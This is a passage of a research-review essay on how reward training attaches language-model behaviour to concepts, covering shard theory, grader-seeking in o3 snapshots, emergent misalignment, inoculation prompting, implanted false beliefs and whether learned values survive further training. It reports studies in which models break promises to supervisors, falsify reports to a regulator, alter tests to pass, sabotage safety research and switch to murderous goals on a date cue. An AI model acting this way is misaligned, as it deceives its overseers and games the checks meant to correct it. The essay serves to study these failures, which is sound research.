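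The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its coding task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, which the researchers prefer because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to change.

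| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one run, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it stopped. It then made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

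The late snapshot already broke its promise in close to 87 per cent of runs before it read any documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, probably because they all discussed honesty and so made it more prominent.

### A belief about the world, attached to the grader

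The late snapshot behaved much as shard theory predicts. Its task and prompt were the same in both conditions, and its behaviour followed a belief it had acquired without reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Anthropic found related evidence inside its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed the model's activations away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This resembles the maze experiment in which researchers edited the channels that tracked the cheese.

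But this is also the attachment Wentworth warned of when he argued that a concept of the labelling process would fit the rewards better than the intended concept. Turner replied that an agent can't attach its behaviour to a labeller before it has a concept of one. That reply is much weaker for a model that has read about graders before its first reward. Turner also expected any value placed on reward to be secondary to values about other things. In these tests, the late o3 snapshot put the grader's wishes ahead of those of users and of the company that built it. In a more trivial example, a request for a random odd number came with a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late snapshot answered 4.

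Turner could point out that the early snapshot presumably also had the concept of a grader, but the grader's wishes influenced it much less. Having the concept was not enough, and its influence grew with long training of a kind he would not recommend. But his carefully chosen scenes would not easily weaken that influence, because the grader's wishes, like the reward feature R in the two-feature example, fit the reward in every scene.

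The idea of natural concepts doesn't support Turner's view either. Højmark and colleagues expect "grader", "user" and "developer" to be natural abstractions that any capable model has strong reason to represent, and they chose the invented European law as a contrast because it has no natural place in the model's situation. If they are right, a model can acquire a good concept of the grader as easily as a good concept of what users want. They also worry that heavy reward training could give models concepts that no human document describes well. An experimenter trying to change a model's beliefs would then face a version of de Blanc's translation problem.

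The o3 study covers a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reward training, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that poorly tuned documents could cause such a null result, since they had needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe. The null result could also mean that Olmo's training didn't produce the tendency.

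Models that have learned to cheat also differ. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two models for passing programming tests until they learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured the average gap in the grader's favour on reading comprehension exercises. It rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood also thought Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

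### Why varied tasks strengthen what they share

In Turner's diamond story, variety protects the intended value, because every task ends at a diamond.

Suppose the two-feature agent trains equally on N tasks, and each task activates one feature of its own and one that all the tasks share. If both features are equally strong and all weights start at zero, each reward raises the two active weights by the same amount. The shared feature gains from every task, so its weight is N times that of any task's own feature, and it contributes N/(N + 1) of the total push towards the rewarded action. That share is half with one task, 90 per cent with nine and 99 per cent with ninety-nine.

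Language models train on tasks as varied as proofs, programs and customer questions, and no object like a diamond appears at the end of every one. The tasks do all include a person's request and something that scores the answer, so training on a variety of them strengthens both the concept of doing what the user wants and the concept of the grader. If the scoring is faultless, it strengthens the two equally. When the grader accepts a bad answer, only the concept of the grader fits the reward.

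This calculation assumes that the shared concept is active from the start, but a real model can solve a task without thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 online essay, examines when reward-seeking would still take over and proposes that more varied training makes this more likely.

 

The essay's model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Reward-seeking becomes more common on a task as long as it succeeds more often than ordinary attempts do, a difference the essay calls the *skill gap*. But ordinary attempts improve with practice and may close the gap before reward-seeking has spread. Reward-seeking can also start with no advantage and still become dominant if it improves faster than ordinary attempts do. What a language model learns on one task may partly carry over to others.

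A stripped-down version gives a sense of the numbers. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking, and suppose that a share c of any change on one task carries over to each of the others. With N tasks in training, the log-odds of reward-seeking on each task rise at the rate

K · p(1 − p) · gap, where K = 1 + (N − 1)c

Suppose c is 0.1, and the skill gap starts at 40 percentage points and shrinks steadily to zero over 50 units of time. The table shows how many tasks it takes for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the gap closes.

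| Share of reward-seeking attempts at the start | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 |

If the habit's starting share is 1 per cent or less, making it ten times rarer means training needs roughly ten times as many tasks to bring it to the same level. The essay's fuller simulations also give a nearly straight line when the starting share and the number of tasks are plotted on logarithmic scales. So a tendency too rare for testers to notice could still take over in a training run that is varied enough.

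The result depends on the assumption that ordinary skills don't transfer between tasks. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, the gap would close K times faster and the number of tasks would not matter. The essay treats its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes checking them on small language models, for example by boosting a model's initial tendency to reason about reward and testing whether a weaker boost is enough when there are more tasks.

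Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several models and training methods.

Seeking reward is only one strategy that works across tasks. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that do equally well in training, and that it has no special advantage over the others. Training on varied tasks therefore narrows down what training can attach to, but it doesn't single out the grader.

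"The grader" can also mean several things. Another reader imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might set its own reward signal to infinity, force the user to exercise forever, or cheer the user on. The essay's author replied that the essay's model doesn't specify how an AI thinks about reward. The AI could think of it as what the grader wants, as what will change its weights, or as a number stored in memory. An AI that asked what a good grader would reward might behave well in new situations. The baby and juice example raises the same difficulty, since training leaves open which of several matching concepts the value is about.

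### Reward strengthens what a model already does

The starting share matters so much in these calculations because reward can only act on behaviour that occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* expresses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If answers multiply in proportion to the reward they earn, then

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

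Suppose 20 of 100 answers mention the grader and receive a reward 90 per cent of the time, while the other 80 receive a reward 60 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.66 and the covariance is 0.048, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20 to about 27 per cent. If both kinds of answer were rewarded equally often, the share would stay at 20 per cent. If no answer mentioned the grader, the covariance would be zero, however often such an answer would have been rewarded.

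The paper tests this on a very small simulated learner. Reward depended on the quality of an answer, and some answers had an extra trait that did not affect reward. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and rarer when it correlated with low quality. If no answer had the trait at the start, it never appeared.

Geodesic focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reward training begins, which it calls the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", because it expects reward training to amplify whatever is common by then. Turner's story relies on a similar assumption, since its agent already sometimes walks up to diamonds before its first reward. Trainers may find it easier to change a model's tendencies before this training than to correct them later.

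### A bad character from narrow examples

Experiments on narrow bad behaviour show that training draws on concepts the model already has. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappeared when they kept the code the same but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

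This training used examples to imitate instead of rewards, but it clearly raises the question of what training attaches to. The examples fit "write insecure code", but training strengthened something like "be malicious". Researchers at OpenAI examined the internals of models that had changed in this way and found a feature that was active in text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

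*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why models trained on bad behaviour in one subject often learn to behave badly in others too. The team could confine the bad behaviour to one subject only by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one fitted the training examples better for the same size of change to the model's weights, and held up better when the researchers disturbed those weights. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that general badness was already a useful concept for predicting what people write.

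This agrees with Turner's expectation that an update favours simple links to concepts the network already represents strongly. It also shows how this can go wrong. An engineer comparing the examples would call "insecure code" the simplest description, but the update may more easily attach to the network's concept of a "malicious assistant".

Reward training can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reward on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage safety research, though neither had been rewarded. While rewarding convincing glass in the hundred-stone example taught the agent to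 like glass, rewarding fake success here seems to have strengthened a concept of the kind of agent that fakes success.

### Moving the lesson to the prompt

If a bad example does harm through the concept it evokes, trainers can try to evoke a different one. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out afterwards. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added a statement to the training prompt that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English afterwards.

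The arithmetic of the sigmoid function suggests one reason. Suppose that a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time and that training continues until it does so 99 per cent of the time. The log-odds of misbehaviour have to rise by about 7.5. If the prompt alone raises the rate to 95 per cent, training only has to add about 1.7. When the trainers remove the prompt, only that 1.7 remains, and the model misbehaves about 22 per cent of the time instead of 99. This estimate is rather pessimistic because it assumes that everything the model learned still applies without the prompt.

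MacDiarmid and colleagues found a result that the sum doesn't fully explain. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. The permission seems to have turned cheating into a case of following instructions. Redwood makes a related point, that inoculation lets a model with well-meant motivations earn close to the highest possible reward. In the hundred-stone example, the equivalent would be telling the agent that convincing glass also counts. The concept "what I was asked for" would then fit all the rewards, and the labelling concept would lose its advantage.

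Changing the prompt can also increase cheating. In the experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, a model trained on correct answers under a changed prompt cheated more, apparently because the answers still contained reasoning aimed at passing the tests. Inoculation doesn't always remove the unwanted lesson. Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context resembles the training. In shard theory's terms, the influence is still there, and the prompt has become part of the context that activates it.

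### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, proposes a different explanation for the same results. A model that predicts human text has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. On this account, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. Insecure code that the user didn't ask for is evidence of a malicious or careless character, who would also behave badly in conversation.

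Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially favours a careful assistant over a malicious one by 1,000 to 1, and that a careful assistant gives harmful medical advice 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one 50 per cent. Each harmful example multiplies the malicious character's odds by 50, so after three examples it leads by 125 to 1, which corresponds to emergent misalignment. The same calculation covers inoculation, because if the prompt asked for harmful advice and both characters would comply equally often, the examples would not change the odds.

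The two accounts agree that training reuses what the model learned by prediction, but they disagree about the unit that training acts on. Shard theory predicts many separate influences, each with its own contexts and reward history. The persona account predicts that traits will arrive together because they go together in people, so it more easily explains why training on code would affect a model's opinions about humanity. Misbehaviour that appears only in contexts resembling the training looks more like a shard, although a single character can also behave differently in different settings.

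The o3 results fit either account. Reward training might have selected something like a character familiar from the pretraining text, such as a student who writes whatever the examiner wants to read. But the grader's influence grew over a long run of training, which had time to build habits that no character in that text possessed. An experimenter could try to tell the accounts apart by testing late snapshots on ungraded tasks, to see whether they also acquire the student's other traits, such as flattery or a lack of interest in the subject once the exam is over.

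## Whether concepts and the behaviour tied to them survive further training

The grader experiments suggest that reward can attach a language model's behaviour to a concept the model already has. Developers usually keep training the model afterwards, and de Blanc objects that a goal may not survive a change in the agent's concepts.

Suppose a network has learned to value diamonds and then trains on something else. A different pattern of activity may come to represent diamonds. The concept may broaden to include convincing glass imitations. Or the network may represent diamonds as before but stop approaching them. Any of these changes can happen without the others, and most experiments measure only one.

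### Similar neighbours, different distances

If capable networks tend to form the same concepts, further training is less likely to change the ones a network already has. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations converge on a shared model of the world as they become more capable, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. This claim is looser than the theorems on natural latents, but easier to test.

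One test gives a vision network a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture-caption pair, researchers list the ten other pairs that each network represents most similarly. The score is the fraction of the ten that appear on both lists. If the lists for a picture of a diamond ring share four pairs, its score is 0.4. With 1,024 pairs, chance alone would give about 0.01.

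Other measures, which compare all the similarities between items at once, can mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated networks look more alike on such measures the more numbers they use to represent each item. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained.

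Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, a common global measure rose closely with the language model's ability before the correction (a correlation of 0.86), but less closely afterwards (0.45). The correlation for the neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the two networks in a pair matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

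You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, while the global measures use distances. They built a global measure without distances. They linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also grew with ability after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the links to agree, the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

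The difference matters for a value that depends on how strongly a feature activates. Suppose two networks both represent cubic zirconia as similar to diamond, but cubic zirconia activates the diamond feature at 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. With a diamond weight of 3, the two-feature agent would approach the cubic zirconia with probability 0.65 in the first network and 0.86 in the second. An agent that only wants clear cases of diamond would hardly be affected.

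Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a representation responds to both diamonds and good fakes, it could be a concept of diamond that is sometimes misapplied, or an accurate concept of "diamond or good fake". Two networks could match perfectly and both have the second concept, which Wentworth feared reward would strengthen.

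Networks with similar representations may use them differently, according to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which describes models that encode information relevant to a problem but don't use it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions, which are the world models an agent would plan with.

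### The same direction before and after finetuning

A more direct test is to follow one model through later training. Researchers often represent a concept as a *direction*, a pattern of activity that they find by taking a network's average activations on examples of the concept and subtracting its average on counterexamples. They can then check whether a direction found in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, still works after finetuning.

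Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones survives post-training. A classifier built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged 95.9 per cent of statements about cities when applied to the instruction-tuned version, compared with 94.7 per cent for a classifier built from the tuned version itself. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the tuned model's own direction did.

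The direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over. The tuned model normally refused 98 per cent of harmful requests and no harmless ones. The table shows what happened when Du and colleagues removed or added refusal directions taken from different versions of the model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
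|---|---|---|
| The tuned model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version finetuned only on examples | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

A model needs some grasp of truth to predict text, but it learns most of its refusals in later training, and the base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests. In this case the concept built by prediction survived further training, while the representation tied to a trained behaviour changed. This suggests that the diamond agent's concept of diamond may be more likely to survive further training than whatever links that concept to approaching diamonds.

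Finetuning can also change how a model uses a representation it already has. Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, recorded a base model's activations on text shortly before such a switch and derived a direction from them. Adding this direction to the finetuned reasoning model's activations made it switch approaches much more often, but had no such effect on the base model. This fits shard theory's claim that training connects existing representations to behaviour, though here the model was trained to imitate another model's reasoning, without reward. Ward and colleagues also found that the direction was active in many places where the model didn't switch, so it is probably only part of the mechanism.

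Reward training seems to change a network less than imitation does. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared models before and after each kind of training. Reward changed the weights by one to two orders of magnitude less, and hardly moved the representations of individual words. They then simplified the change to each weight matrix, keeping only the part that has the form

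change = σ · u · vᵀ

Each simplified change makes a layer respond to one input pattern, v, by adding one fixed output pattern, u, with strength σ. These changes recovered about 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. They look a lot like the simple links that Turner expects reward to create. But Cai and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning and did not show that the input patterns correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

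Small changes to the weights can still substantially change activations in the later layers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder fitted to the base model to track which features were active during reward training. The overlap with the original set of active features fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716, and the largest change in any feature was nearly five times as large in a layer near the output as in the early layers. The autoencoder missed about half of the variation in the activations, so these results capture only part of the change.

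*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the base version of a small model with a public version that had gone through reward training. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had turned by about 63 degrees, yet a new classifier could still separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly. However, a classifier that used only the words in the questions did nearly as well, which weakens the second result. Nabi didn't run the training, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the turn.

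If further training turned the direction that represents a concept, the behaviour tied to that concept would weaken unless the rest of the network adjusted. If an agent's diamond direction turned by 63 degrees and the weights still read the old direction, they would pick up only 45 per cent of the signal. An agent that used to approach diamonds with probability 0.95 would then do so with probability 0.80. A new classifier would still classify diamonds the same way, and the concept's meaning would be unchanged.

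Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon *representational drift*. The set of neurons active during a familiar task gradually changes over days or weeks, but the animal performs the task as well as before. Performance may hold up because the drift mostly affects activity that later stages of the brain don't use, or because those stages keep adjusting, helped by practice and feedback. An agent still receiving rewards could adjust in the same way, but one that goes on learning only by prediction would get no such correction.

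### How far a new belief spreads

Experimenters can also finetune a model on documents that present an invented claim as true, the method Højmark and colleagues used to change o3's beliefs about its grader. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one invented claim at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it held on to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true claims.

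One model was finetuned on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then answered direct questions about baking and did related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Beliefs implanted this way generally carried over to such tasks. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Telling models that they had just been finetuned on something false made only a small difference.

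Training implanted the absurd claims less deeply. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when it had to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the mistake. In a stricter test on a smaller model, a classifier trained on the model's activations could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

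This is discouraging for anyone hoping to study ontology change by finetuning, since a revolution in physics would contradict much of what a model knows. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a real discovery comes with evidence that also explains the old observations, while the invented law of gravity conflicts with nearly everything else the model has read.

Implanting a belief can also change concepts that the training documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) asked models whether things such as actual places, Hogwarts and an invented river were real. Models finetuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Many values depend on that distinction, including a wish for real diamonds.

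Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of invented facts, each introduced by a statement of the fact. The model then tended to accept new facts stated in the same way. On simple questions, it acted on such a fact without citing the prompt 86 per cent of the time after training on 10,000 facts, up from 65 per cent after 100 and 9 per cent before training. It kept most of its sense of what was real, but gave up the new facts more easily when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it does, so a model that is only pretending could also count.

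A consistent reasoner would revise every belief that depends on a new fact and no others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes two models that didn't do this. The 3-billion-parameter model updated related beliefs but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model changed fewer unrelated beliefs but didn't always update the related ones.

### Good behaviour under pressure

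The most extensive evidence on whether trained behaviour lasts comes from a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult situations that tested them in twelve fields, from medicine to law. They used these situations for 5 per cent of a model's reward training and ordinary tasks for the rest. They trained a comparison model for just as long on ordinary tasks alone.

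The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpfulness, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. It also refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of test cases compared with 13.2 per cent for the second model, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered.

In a third model, the special 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment, and it fits the persona account's prediction that traits appear together. A model trained on all the multi-domain situations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the conversations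 alone weren't responsible for the gains.

The word "persistent" in the title refers to two tests. In one, a prompt told the model to play a careless medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the specially trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts.

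In the other test, the researchers finetuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before any reward training | Model rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
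| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one rewarded for good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model had received no reward training, so long reward training of any kind might have made a model's behaviour harder to change.

Neither test shows whether good behaviour survives months of ordinary training on code and mathematics, where nobody is rewarding it or trying to undo it. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention one result closer to this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour, and some of the benefit lasted through later reward training. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which bad behaviour survived safety training, so persistence helps only if the right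 value formed first.

### A change of ontology after the goal has formed

None of these experiments replaces an agent's ontology after it has acquired a goal, so they are only indirect evidence about an ontological crisis. The convergence studies compare different networks, most of them trained on data that people chose, and don't follow one network as it stops using a concept. Instruction and reward training puts little pressure on a model to drop its concepts, since practising sums or refusals teaches it almost nothing about what the world is made of.

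Even bold invented claims use familiar concepts. A model that believes gravity follows an inverse cube law still needs the concepts of gravity, mass and distance to state that law. OpenAI's harmful finetuning trained a model against honesty without changing what honesty means.

A direct test would first train an agent to predict a simulated world, then reward it for collecting, say, a certain kind of gem. The rewards would then stop, but the agent would keep learning by prediction, now with instruments that reveal the gems were never one kind of thing. The experimenter would then watch what the agent collected. The rewards have to stop because they could otherwise attach the behaviour to a new concept and hide the old value's failure.

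The nearest result so far involves a change of context. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Its behaviour depended on its belief about the date, much as a rat's depends on its belief about where the water is. But the model had presumably read about both films, so it already had another version of the character to switch to. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, has to work out what its old goal means in the new ontology.
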